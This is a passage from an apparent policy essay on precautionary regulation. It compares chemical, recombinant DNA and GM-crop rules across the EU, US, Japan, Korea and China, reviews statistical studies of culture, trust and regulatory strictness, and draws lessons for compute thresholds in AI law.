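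The EU has also been slow to make decisions, even with data. In January 2023 five governments proposed a general restriction on PFAS, the large family of "forever chemicals". More than three years later, the responsible commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said it could still come by the end of 2026, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a research foundation. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026) reports that the EU adopted 11 other restrictions between 2022 and July 2026. That is far more than the EPA managed in its first three decades under TSCA, but few compared with 20,000 registered substances.

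The European Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020, partly to improve registration files and the policing of imports. It repeatedly postponed the proposal, and in September 2025 its internal quality-control board rejected a draft. Roswall abandoned the revision on April 27, 2026, saying that companies needed legal certainty. Squire Patton Boggs' *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) describes the decision as a response to pressure from member states, notably Germany, which has a large chemical industry. The Commission may still raise the data requirements for low-tonnage chemicals by amending the technical annexes, but a plan to register polymers appears to have been dropped.

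Industry welcomed the decision. Campaigners counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry, and 14 with civil society groups. The count doesn't show who persuaded whom, but the episode fits an explanation based on domestic interests better than one based on a precautionary culture. Those interests kept REACH from expanding but did not dismantle it, which suggests that a burden of proof is hard to move in either direction once companies have adapted to it.

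### A tonne and a FLOP

Tonnage is the closest precedent for the compute thresholds in European and American AI laws. A company usually knows how much of a chemical it makes, just as a developer knows roughly how much computation it has bought, so both figures are easy to collect. Thresholds based on either one also spare small operators, including most researchers.

Tonnage is only loosely tied to hazard. Dioxins can harm people in minute quantities, while factories handle many fairly harmless substances by the thousand tonnes. Tonnage is a better guide to exposure, because more people tend to come into contact with a substance that companies produce in bulk. Compute, by contrast, is a rough guide to what a model can do but a very poor guide to how many people will use it. The number of users would be a closer equivalent to tonnage.

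Tonnage thresholds tolerate mistakes better than compute thresholds. As a chemical's use spreads, its annual tonnage grows and the company must submit more data. A model that starts below a compute threshold stays below it however many people use it, unless someone trains it further. A FLOP threshold also becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve, whereas a tonne of solvent is as toxic now as it was in 2006, so the EU has never had to adjust its four tonnage thresholds for technical progress.

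Firms can game tonnage because REACH counts it separately for each manufacturer or importer. Ten importers bringing in 900 kilograms each don't have to register, but a single importer bringing in the same nine tonnes does. A manufacturer can also hold production at 99 tonnes to avoid the more expensive animal studies. Rules on compute have to address similar questions, such as whether to combine training by related companies and whether to count the computation used for an older model toward a new model built on it.

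REACH bases its requirements on hazard as well as tonnage. It gave substances already known to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm the earliest deadline, 2010, from one tonne upwards. Many existing substances made in amounts of one to ten tonnes need only a reduced set of data unless there are signs that they may be hazardous. Authorisation depends on a substance's properties and generally applies at any tonnage. The law thus uses quantity to decide who must investigate and hazard to decide what companies may do afterwards. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, using compute as a first filter and capability thresholds to decide on safeguards.

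American regulators also used quantity thresholds. The voluntary programme covered chemicals in volumes of a million pounds or more, and the EPA gives new chemicals a shorter review if a company makes no more than 10 tonnes a year. A numerical trigger is therefore weak evidence of a precautionary culture. REACH differed because a company that crossed the threshold had to produce data, whether or not anyone suspected harm.

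### Poisoned rice oil and borrowed thresholds

In 1968 polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial fluids that barely break down in nature, leaked into rice oil at a factory in western Japan. About 14,000 people reported symptoms, including severe skin disease. Five years later Japan passed the Chemical Substances Control Law, one of the first laws to require the government to evaluate new chemicals before they reached the market.

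The poisoning shaped the law's content as well as its timing. Officials first asked whether a new substance broke down in the environment, then whether it built up in living things, and then whether it was toxic over the long term. PCBs fail all three tests. A toxic substance that broke down easily could pass without a long-term toxicity test, because the law was designed to catch chemicals like PCBs. Japan added a category for other dangerous chemicals in 1986, after solvents turned up in groundwater, and began to consider harm to wildlife only in 2003.

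PCBs alarmed Americans too, and TSCA singles them out for a ban, but Congress left the EPA to find the risks of other chemicals. Japan responded to PCBs with a general duty to evaluate new chemicals, while the United States responded with a specific prohibition. An alarming event alone cannot explain that difference. Culture might explain it, but so might the fact that the mass poisoning happened in Japan.

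South Korea took the idea for its chemicals law from Europe before it had a scare of its own. The environment ministry published its first draft of a REACH-style law in early 2011. In August of that year, health officials linked fatal lung disease to disinfectants that families had been adding to humidifiers, a disaster that eventually killed well over a thousand people. The National Assembly passed the law, widely known as K-REACH, in 2013. The scare probably helped it pass and made it stricter. The law at first required registration of new substances in any amount, and later from 100 kilograms a year. In 2025, after years of complaints from industry, the government raised the threshold to one tonne, the same as in the EU.

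China introduced a notification system for new chemicals in 2003 and revised it in 2010, with data requirements that rose at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. These thresholds do not follow from chemistry, so their appearance in Chinese law is good evidence that China copied them from Europe. But state control is stronger in China and closer to licensing, because a company needs a registration certificate from the authorities before it may start. Since 2021 the Chinese rules have relied less on tonnage and more on whether a substance is persistent, accumulates in living things or is toxic.

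All five jurisdictions began by demanding more evidence about new chemicals than about those already on sale. Europe required companies to supply the missing data on old substances from 2007, and South Korea is doing so in stages up to 2030. In Japan, the government decided in 2009 to collect annual tonnages and assess the priority substances itself, and the United States gave the EPA a similar task in 2016. China still exempts most existing substances from registration. Support from the companies, workers and customers who already depend on old chemicals seems to explain this shared leniency better than administrative culture, which differs across the five. New chemicals have hardly anyone to defend them.

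## Biotechnology: from shared caution to opposite rules

In the early 1970s, genetic engineering had no established users to defend it, and the first people to ask for strict rules were the scientists who would have to follow them. They had just learned to move genes between species, using a technique called recombinant DNA. Typically, a researcher takes a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, splices in a piece from another organism and puts the loop back into a bacterium, which then copies the foreign DNA whenever it divides. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some researchers worried that they might accidentally create a new infectious disease.

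In July 1974, although no accident had occurred, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, covered experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and those that would insert DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, with stricter standards at the beginning. They expected the first estimates to be "difficult and intuitive".

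### Containment by type of experiment

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the guidelines' four levels of physical containment. A P1 laboratory followed the ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 kept air flowing into the room so that nothing drifted out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

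The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, which depended on how badly the bacteria would fare if they escaped. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not normally settle in the gut. EK2 was a weakened version that let the inserted DNA survive outside the laboratory no more than once in 100 million times. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness had also held up in animal tests. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out which experiments needed which levels. These were the requirements for inserting random fragments of an organism's whole DNA into *E. coli*:

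| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Monkeys and other primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The NIH guidelines were an early if-then system. A researcher could insert monkey DNA only once the required safeguards were in place. As of January 1977, NIH had not certified any EK3 strain, so work with monkey DNA required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. A researcher who could show that a fragment was at least 99% pure and free of harmful genes could lower either physical or biological containment by one level. The guidelines put off some experiments altogether, including work with the DNA of dangerous pathogens and any release of modified organisms outdoors.

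Nobody could measure the hazard, so the guidelines used the source of the DNA as a proxy, on the theory that primate cells were most likely to contain viruses that infect people. Like training compute, the source was easy to check but only loosely connected to harm. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quotes an admission in the guidelines that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on". The advisory committee did vote on them. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, written while he was NIH director, Fredrickson calls this "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

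A regulator could hardly have defended such rules under the Supreme Court's later benzene opinion, since it would have had no estimate of the risk. NIH didn't have to meet that standard, because it made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Other federal agencies did the same, and most companies complied voluntarily. Talbot counts 16 bills on the subject in Congress in 1977, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. America's early caution came from scientists and a research funder, so it is weaker evidence of what American legislators would accept.

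### How the levels came down

By Fredrickson's account, the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. But they contained no procedure for amendments, and they hardly changed for 30 months. He also regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted specialists in infection, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

Experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and agreed that the *E. coli* strain K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH scientists also tested a bad case directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. Most of the mice did not catch the virus. Opponents had sued to stop this experiment, but a court refused to block it in March 1978. If they had won, the lawsuit would have prevented research that could help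 settle the dispute over the risk.

In December 1978 NIH lowered most of the containment levels and exempted the experiments it thought safest. It also let anyone propose further changes, which the committee would discuss in public after a comment period. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that about 80% of studies used E. coli K-12, and that NIH lowered containment for many of these in January 1980 and exempted K-12 research in July 1981. Some scientists wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

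The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee, estimates in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the lack of a revision procedure did more damage than the strict starting levels. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, and puts much more weight on political and commercial pressure than on new evidence. This view has some merit, since the Falmouth consensus concerned one strain and NIH soon exempted a few other hosts as well. But no recombinant bacterium has caused the epidemic that people feared in 1974, so the relaxation seems to have been right, whatever the motives.

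Britain developed similar rules through a different process. Fredrickson writes that the Americans produced an extensive code while the British let minimum rules evolve case by case, as Vogel's account of national styles would predict. According to Walters, several industrialised countries then relaxed their rules roughly in parallel. In the early 1980s, rules on the two sides of the Atlantic differed more in style than in strictness.

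### Two triggers for crops

By then companies wanted to use modified organisms outdoors, where physical containment is impossible. Fogelman points out in a law article that regulators had to decide before a release whether its risks were unreasonable, although nobody could fully assess them until after the experiment.

The Reagan administration answered in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The administration considered genetic modification no more dangerous in itself than other methods, so it judged existing laws on particular products to be enough. The Food and Drug Administration would handle food and medicines, the EPA pesticides and some microbes, and the Department of Agriculture plants. Congress did not pass a new law, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would regulate food from modified crops like any other food unless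 the modification had changed its composition in some important way.

The European Community (now the EU) did pass such a law, Directive 90/220, in April 1990. Anyone who wanted to release or sell a genetically modified organism first needed consent, based on an assessment of the risks to health and the environment. The trigger was the process used to make the organism, and the law covered any organism whose genetic material had been changed in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. This was precautionary licensing, and it applied whether or not anyone had a reason to suspect a particular plant. Directive 2001/18 replaced the law in 2001 but kept the trigger. It also limited consents to ten years, required monitoring after sale, and referred explicitly to the precautionary principle.

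Both directives exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders damage the DNA of seeds with radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants. As a result, a company needed no authorisation to sell herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape produced by chemical mutagenesis, but it did need authorisation if it had inserted a gene to achieve much the same effect.

The American system also depended on how a plant was made, more than its reputation suggests. The Department of Agriculture regulated a modified plant only if the developer had used a "plant pest" to make it. Most early crops met this condition because genetic engineers usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants.

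### The approval halt

How strict a licensing system is depends heavily on who grants the licences. Under its process trigger, the EU approved more than a dozen modified products before October 1998, and then none until May 2004. In June 1999 five governments, including France's and Italy's, said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified food. The directive had not changed, but enough governments withheld their votes, and the Commission did not push the approvals through without them.

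The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had unduly delayed approvals. It also found that six member states had imposed bans without a proper risk assessment, the same fault that the WTO had found in Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe or whether Europe could require approval before sale, so the process trigger remained in place.

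The EU resumed approvals with a sweetcorn for eating, but very few farmers in Europe grow genetically modified crops. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban cultivation of an EU-approved crop, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. Meanwhile, European livestock farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya.

### Gene editing and the 2001 exemption

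In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a tool that can change DNA at a chosen place, sometimes by a single letter. A French farmers' union and other groups brought case C-528/16, and in July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption for mutagenesis did not cover plants edited this way. The exemption covered only methods with a long safety record, so plants made with methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 needed full authorisation.

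The ruling put a plant with one deliberate change under much stricter rules than a plant in which radiation had caused many random ones. The court reasoned that the new methods could produce modified varieties much faster and in much greater numbers. But the law had become hard to enforce. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) notes that laboratories cannot tell some edited plants from plants in which the same mutation arose naturally or through ordinary breeding.

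The EU adopted that regulation on June 17, 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on July 16, 2026 but will not apply until July 17, 2028, and edited plants remain subject to the old rules until then. It creates two categories. A plant belongs to category 1 if ordinary breeding could have produced it, which the regulation defines mainly by counting changes:

- An edit may replace or insert no more than 20 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), but it may delete any number.
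- No protein-coding sequence may contain more than three such edits.
- Developers may also insert or substitute longer sequences that breeders could obtain by crossing, under certain conditions.
- The total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the genome, so a species with more copies may have more changes.

Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1. Once the authorities have verified that a plant qualifies for category 1, it is exempt from the old law on modified organisms, including the requirements for a risk assessment and authorisation. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that category 1 seed must still carry a label and that organic farmers may not use it. Category 2 covers all other edited plants. They still need authorisation, and member states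 may ban their cultivation.

The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the reform as a move towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up. The move is only partial, because plants with genes from species they could not cross with stay under the 2001 directive. The new regulation states that nothing indicates a need to adapt the directive's requirements for these plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, add that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no separate pathway.

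The new limits do not measure danger either, since changing one nucleotide can affect a plant far more than changing 30. The regulation relies on equivalence, the argument that an edited plant should be about as risky as a conventional plant with similar changes. That is reasonable if people accept the risks of conventional breeding, which they mostly do. Opponents say the European Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026).

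### An American rule that missed new methods

The American trigger also became outdated, in its case because it did not cover many plants made with newer methods. Developers learned to shoot genes into plant cells on tiny metal particles, without using *Agrobacterium*. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture concluded that its rules did not cover a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass that the garden company Scotts had made this way. It later reached the same conclusion about many gene-edited plants and a gene-edited mushroom that browns more slowly.

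In 2020 the department replaced these rules. It exempted plants with certain single changes that ordinary breeding could achieve and planned to review others according to their traits. Farming and environmental groups sued. On December 2, 2024, a federal district court in California threw out the new rule because the department had not adequately justified its exemptions or explained why it had changed its earlier positions.

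The decision restored the old rules, including the plant-pest trigger, under which many edited plants had not needed review. It fits Kagan's account of American agencies and shows that courts can block efforts to loosen rules as well as efforts to tighten them.

### Why the two sides parted

Europe adopted its process trigger in 1990, six years before the BSE crisis broke, so the crisis cannot explain that choice. It better explains the approval halt. Shipments of genetically modified American soya began to reach Europe in late 1996, a few months into the crisis, when official assurances about food had become much less convincing. Even then, people did not automatically oppose modified food. Between 1996 and 1999, British shoppers bought more than a million cans of tomato purée clearly labelled as made from modified tomatoes.

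Commercial interests explain part of the split. American farmers adopted the new crops quickly and wanted to export them. European supermarkets sold a lot of food under their own brands, and from 1998 several competed to remove modified ingredients. However, Europe had large crop biotechnology companies, such as Zeneca and AgrEvo, and they could not prevent the directive or the halt. The commercial explanation fits the recent reform better. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farm organisations and cooperatives, called the vote a "landmark decision".

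EU institutions explain much of the rest. Denmark passed its own gene technology law in 1986 and Germany was preparing one, so the Commission had a reason to propose a common rule before national laws divided the market. Later, a minority of governments could stall approvals, and a divided EU was slow to change the law. Counting from the court's ruling, the reform took almost eight years to be adopted and will take ten to apply. The Commission proposed it in July 2023, and Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* reports that the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement only in December 2025, "after a long and rocky road".

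England provides a rough test of this explanation. Britain left the EU in 2020, and in 2023 its Parliament passed a law that exempted gene-edited plants in England from the rules on genetically modified organisms if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. The public and the civil service were much the same as before, so EU membership had probably kept the old trigger in place. The test is imperfect because the governing Conservatives also wanted to show that leaving had benefits, and Scotland and Wales did not follow England.

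Party control explains only the initial American choice. The Reagan administration preferred to avoid new regulation, but presidents of both parties have kept the basic framework for forty years.

Administrative culture is a poor explanation of how much evidence a government needs, because the United States began with strict rules against hazards that nobody had observed, and Europe exempted edited plants in 2026. Culture better explains why rules persist. Europe's process trigger has lasted 36 years, through a defeat at the WTO and a series of scientific advances, and it still applies to plants with genes from unrelated species. Jasanoff's civic epistemologies could account for this if Europeans consider how a plant was made relevant to whether it is acceptable. But voting rules that protect existing law would also make the trigger persist, and England's quick departure from it supports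 that explanation.

### How a method trigger ages

A trigger tied to a method works only while the method is a good indicator of the hazard. In 1990 genetic engineering mostly meant moving genes between species, which ordinary breeding could not do. Once developers could also make small changes of the kind that occur naturally, Europe's trigger covered plants that there was little reason to regulate, while the American trigger left out plants much like those it already covered.

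A compute threshold for AI also depends on how a model is made, and as algorithms improve it is likely to miss models it should cover, which is how the American rules failed. A capability threshold is closer to judging the finished plant, but it requires a test of the capability that matters. The new European regulation avoids that difficulty by counting genetic edits, a better proxy than the one it replaced.

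A poor proxy does less damage when regulators can correct it quickly. The source of the DNA was a crude guide to danger in 1976, but once NIH had adopted a revision procedure, it could fix a mistake within months. A fast procedure also makes it easy to weaken a rule under pressure, and nearly all of NIH's revisions loosened the guidelines. Under the new European regulation, the Commission must report on how the rules are working between three and seven years after the first decision under them, and every five years after that. Those intervals are long for a field in which CRISPR gene editing went from first description to a Nobel Prize in eight years.

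## What statistical comparisons of precaution and culture show

Researchers often compare how America and Europe treat chemicals and genetically modified crops because the differences are so large. Hazards that both treat alike attract much less attention, so a researcher who picks well-known cases will tend to find big differences. To learn how far America and Europe differ in general, researchers have to choose hazards without knowing how each comparison will turn out.

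### One hundred risks drawn at random

For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) collected the lists of risks in English-language studies published since 1970. They merged duplicates and dropped items that no government could sensibly regulate, such as a friend who does not appreciate a gift. That left 2,878 risks, including crime, medicines, road accidents, pollution and terrorism, from which they drew 100 at random.

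Two researchers then scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored a year +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if the rules were equal or the researchers could not tell. A side that acted first kept the point every year until the other caught up, so the scores reflected both how early and how strictly each side acted. Where an American state or a single European country had gone further than the federal government or the EU, the researchers tried to use its rules. They gave each score a confidence weight from 0 to 3, so well-documented cases counted for more.

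Over the whole period, the weighted average was 0.04, very slightly towards Europe, and the unweighted average was −0.02, very slightly towards America. Neither differed significantly from zero.

The averages changed little until about 1990 and then drifted towards relatively stricter European rules. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted score rose by 0.06 and the unweighted score by 0.12. A shift of that size would occur if three to six of the 100 risks switched completely from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and nothing else changed. The drift after 1989 may be due to chance. Its t-statistic is 1.46 for the weighted scores and 1.71 for the unweighted ones, and only the second is significant even at the lenient 10% level. Hammitt and colleagues warn that their tests probably overstate the significance.

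| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards stricter European rules | 21 |
| Shift towards stricter American rules | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

If each of the 35 risks that shifted had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about three times in ten. Only five of the 21 reversed completely, with America stricter at the start and Europe stricter at the end. One risk reversed in the opposite direction.

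The method makes the United States and Europe look somewhat more alike than they are, because it counts missing information as a tie. The researchers found nothing on 12 of the 33 risks in the first row. The trend could also be partly an illusion, because the team worked in the United States and found old American rules more easily than old European ones, which would make America look stricter in the 1970s. One scorer tended to treat missing European rules as a sign of greater American strictness, while the other scored such cases as ties. Their weighted scores differed by 0.10 on average, which is more than the whole weighted shift, although both found the same drift after 1990.

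A bigger problem for this question is that the scores measure strictness, which is only loosely related to tolerance for uncertainty. Hammitt and colleagues did not try to establish when evidence about each risk emerged, so a government that always waited for proof could still score as more precautionary if the other side did less. It would get credit, for example, for restricting smoking decades after the science was settled. The study is good evidence against a general difference in strictness but much weaker evidence about how much proof each side required.

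### What remains of the reversal

The random sample gives little support to Vogel's claim that America was generally stricter before 1990 and Europe afterwards. Wiener, Hammitt and two other editors included a later version of the comparison, led by Brendon Swedlow, and a dozen case studies in their 2011 book *The Reality of Precaution*. The case studies found Europe more precautionary about modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, and the United States more precautionary about tobacco, fine particles in the air, terrorism and mad cow disease. The mad cow finding is surprising, given Europe's experience of the disease, but American regulators were especially strict about the risk that donated blood could carry the human form. Fabry and Garbasso (2014) write in their synthesis of the book that claims of a more precautionary Europe rest largely on stereotypes and generalisations.

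In his reply, *A more Sophisticated Understanding of the Politics of Precaution* (2013), Vogel argued that the two books disagree mainly because they examine different cases. His book concerns important risks that businesses cause, and he suspected that the random sample would show a larger shift towards Europe if the researchers weighted each risk by its importance.

Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, tested the first part of this reply. They judged that businesses cause at least 80 of the 100 risks, directly or indirectly. All five complete reversals were in that group, so counting only business-caused risks raises their share from 5% to just 6%. They also found it hard to separate these risks from the rest. Vogel left out mad cow disease in blood on the grounds that business did not cause the risk, although hospitals and blood banks are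 businesses.

On importance, they point out that tobacco and fine particles do some of the greatest damage to health, and that America has been stricter about both since 1990. They add that the 5% or 6% of risks that reversed would have to matter many times more than the other 94% or 95% for Vogel's claim to hold. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because another 16 risks moved part of the way towards Europe, and a few very large hazards among them could shift a weighted average substantially. Climate change alone might do so, depending on how importance is measured. Vogel may therefore be right about the risks that people argue over most, but he chose his cases by hand, so they cannot show that the pattern is general even among important risks.

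Wiener and colleagues also challenge one of Vogel's explanations for the reversal, the growing American demand for rigorous assessment. Presidents Carter and Reagan ordered agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules about a decade before 1990, and the EU adopted similar assessments from 2001. On this timing, assessment should have restrained American regulation before the supposed reversal and European regulation after it. The benzene ruling also came well before 1990, in 1980. A demand for evidence can take years to affect the rules that agencies write, so the objection doesn't rule out Vogel's explanation, but it makes 1990 look like an odd turning point.

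Vogel and his critics agree that a fixed national attitude to risk cannot explain what they observed. The statistics do not refute his older claim that countries differ in how they write and enforce rules, because nobody in this dispute measured those differences. Knowing only whether a rule was European or American would have been very little help in predicting how strict it was. The contrast between Europe's AI Act and American federal policy is one more case that people notice because it is stark.

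### The United States and China

*Comparing U.S. and Chinese Environmental Risk Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, describes how Xu and Wiener used a similar method to score both countries' written rules on 45 randomly chosen environmental risks as of January 2017. American rules were stricter on 27 risks, Chinese rules were stricter on 13, and the two were equally strict on five. The average score favoured the United States by only 0.06, on a scale where zero means equal strictness, which is a smaller difference than one would expect between the two countries. China was stricter on transport and agriculture, and the United States on energy, manufacturing and chemicals.

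They conclude that the results cast doubt on the idea of unified national styles. The average supports them, but the cases are less evenly split than they suggest, with America stricter twice as often as China. If each of the 40 unequal cases had been a coin toss, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 4%. The differences seem to be frequent but small, or to partly cancel out. In 22 of the 45 cases, the country with the stricter rules overall was laxer on some point.

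Both random-sample studies compare what the law requires, so an unenforced standard would score as highly as an enforced one. This limitation matters more for China than for Europe.

### Three questions for IBM employees

These studies measure rules, and any link to culture has to be inferred. Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index measures attitudes separately, which at least avoids inferring a culture from the laws it is supposed to explain. Its data come from surveys of IBM employees in over 70 countries, mostly between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede helped to run the surveys and later built the index from the answers to three questions:

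- whether employees should keep to company rules even when they think that breaking one would be in the company's best interests, a question quoted by James Madison University
- how often they felt nervous or tense at work
- how long they expected to stay with the company.

The index is 300 minus 30 times the average answer about rules, 40 times the average answer about stress, and the percentage of employees who planned to leave within five years. Employees answered the first two questions on five-point scales, where a low number meant strong support for rules or frequent stress. A country therefore scores high if its employees strongly supported rules, were often stressed and planned to stay.

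If two countries' average answers about stress differ by half a point, their scores differ by 20, which is more than the gap between Germany and the United States. Most scores fall between 0 and 100, but *Dimension data matrix*, on Hofstede's website, lists Greece's original score as 112. The same page includes advice to take the scores "with a grain of salt" and quotes Hofstede's remark that "dimensions do not exist", by which he meant that they are mental tools for understanding.

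None of the questions concerns technology, government or scientific evidence. IBM's staff were also not typical of their countries. Hofstede argued that comparing people in the same company holds employer and occupation fairly constant, so the remaining differences reflect nationality. That is reasonable for comparing workplaces, but using a salesman's nervousness in 1970 to explain a ministry's decision about AI models in 2025 requires a long chain of assumptions.

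Later research has also questioned whether the index measures a single trait. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (2020) notes that recent studies had exposed serious problems with uncertainty avoidance, including that its components do not reliably vary together. People in a country can be tense without being fond of rules. Alipour (2019), in *The conceptual difference really matters*, points out that researchers often use Hofstede's scores and GLOBE's interchangeably, even though the two are negatively correlated.

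### Seven scores and seven rules

Hofstede's scores for most large economies are easy to find. Sauter's *Decision Support Systems For Business Intelligence* reprints those for the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, and Boyd's *Geert Hofstede Cultural Dimensions* gives one for China. The score for South Korea comes from *Uncertainty avoidance* (2022), a chapter of a Wikiversity book.

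| Country | Uncertainty avoidance | Main approach to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 92 | A law that promotes AI and sets no penalties for developers |
| France | 86 | The EU's AI Act, with binding duties above a compute threshold |
| South Korea | 85 | A binding national law with a compute threshold |
| Germany | 65 | The EU's AI Act, as in France |
| United States | 46 | No general federal law on frontier models, but disclosure laws in several states |
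| United Kingdom | 35 | Existing regulators and voluntary testing by a government institute |
| China | 30 | Security assessment and filing before many public AI services launch |

The table only partly supports a cultural explanation. In the middle of the table, France, South Korea and Germany score higher than the United States and Britain, and have binding rules with numerical triggers. But Japan has the highest score and one of the lightest laws, while China has the lowest score and the rules closest to licensing.

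France and Germany share one law, so the table contains at most six independent cases. If the EU, South Korea and China count as strict because they impose binding duties across their whole territory, and the EU's score is the average of France's and Germany's, the strict group averages about 64 and the other group about 58. That gap is far too small to be meaningful. It is debatable whether the United States also belongs in the strict group because of its state laws, which Hammitt and colleagues would have counted. Including it reverses the result, with the strict group averaging 59 and the other group 64.

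Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence. There are 20 ways to pick three jurisdictions out of six, so the three strict ones would also have the three highest scores one time in 20 by chance. The chance of a match doubles to one in ten if the researcher would also have accepted the opposite pattern, on the grounds that people who dislike vague duties might resist new rules. The six jurisdictions also differ in wealth, political system and the size of their AI industries, and six cases are too few to control for those differences.

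China's score is particularly doubtful. Hofstede estimated it because the IBM surveys did not cover the mainland, and Boyd marks it with an asterisk. James Madison University's teaching notes group China with Japan as high in uncertainty avoidance. If that were right, China would fit the theory and Japan would be the only clear exception. A test that depends this heavily on one estimated number cannot confirm or refute the theory.

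### Distrust and the demand for rules

Research on trust covers more countries and offers a clearer mechanism. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) found in *Regulation and Distrust* that countries where people trust one another less regulate their economies more. They measured distrust with the World Values Survey, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether "you need to be very careful". They measured regulation mainly by the number of steps an entrepreneur had to complete to open a business legally in 1999.

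Across 57 countries, distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in this measure. After controls for income, education and population, a country where the share of distrustful people is ten percentage points higher has about 15% more steps. The link to employment law is weaker, with distrust accounting for only 11% of the variation. Among poor countries, the correlation between distrust and regulation disappears. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to former socialist countries, which had recently deregulated although their people still trusted each other very little.

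In their model, parents decide whether to raise children to consider others. Children who grow up inconsiderate impose costs on everyone else if they start a business, for example by polluting. When voters expect many such people, they restrict who may open a business, even if the officials in charge take bribes. Parents then have less reason to raise considerate children, because fewer of those children will be able to run a business honestly. A society can therefore settle into either high trust with light rules or low trust with heavy rules, and either state sustains itself.

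The model explains why people in badly governed countries often want more government. Surveys of individuals support it, though the effects can be small. On a ten-point scale, people who distrusted others placed themselves only 0.16 points closer to the view that government should take more responsibility. In former socialist countries, distrustful people were four percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable, twice the effect of being unemployed.

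Causation could run either way, and the model implies that it runs both ways. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that affects one variable and has no direct effect on the other. Aghion and colleagues considered the origin of each country's legal system, which influences how much the country regulates. But colonists who brought their laws also brought their beliefs, so legal origin could affect trust directly.

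Aghion and colleagues looked instead at the end of socialism, when governments gave up much of their control of the economy within a few years. Between about 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 percentage points more in formerly socialist countries than in the OECD, the group of mostly rich democracies. That fits the idea that sudden deregulation damages trust. However, the corresponding rises in distrust of companies and of other people were not statistically significant, so Aghion and colleagues overstate their results when they say the findings confirm all their predictions. Many other things went wrong in the 1990s that could also have made people distrust officials.

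The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) criticises the study for relying on cross-country correlations from a single period and for not testing whether causation runs both ways. The criticism is accurate for the main result but a little harsh on the study as a whole, which also includes survey evidence and tries to use the end of socialism as evidence.

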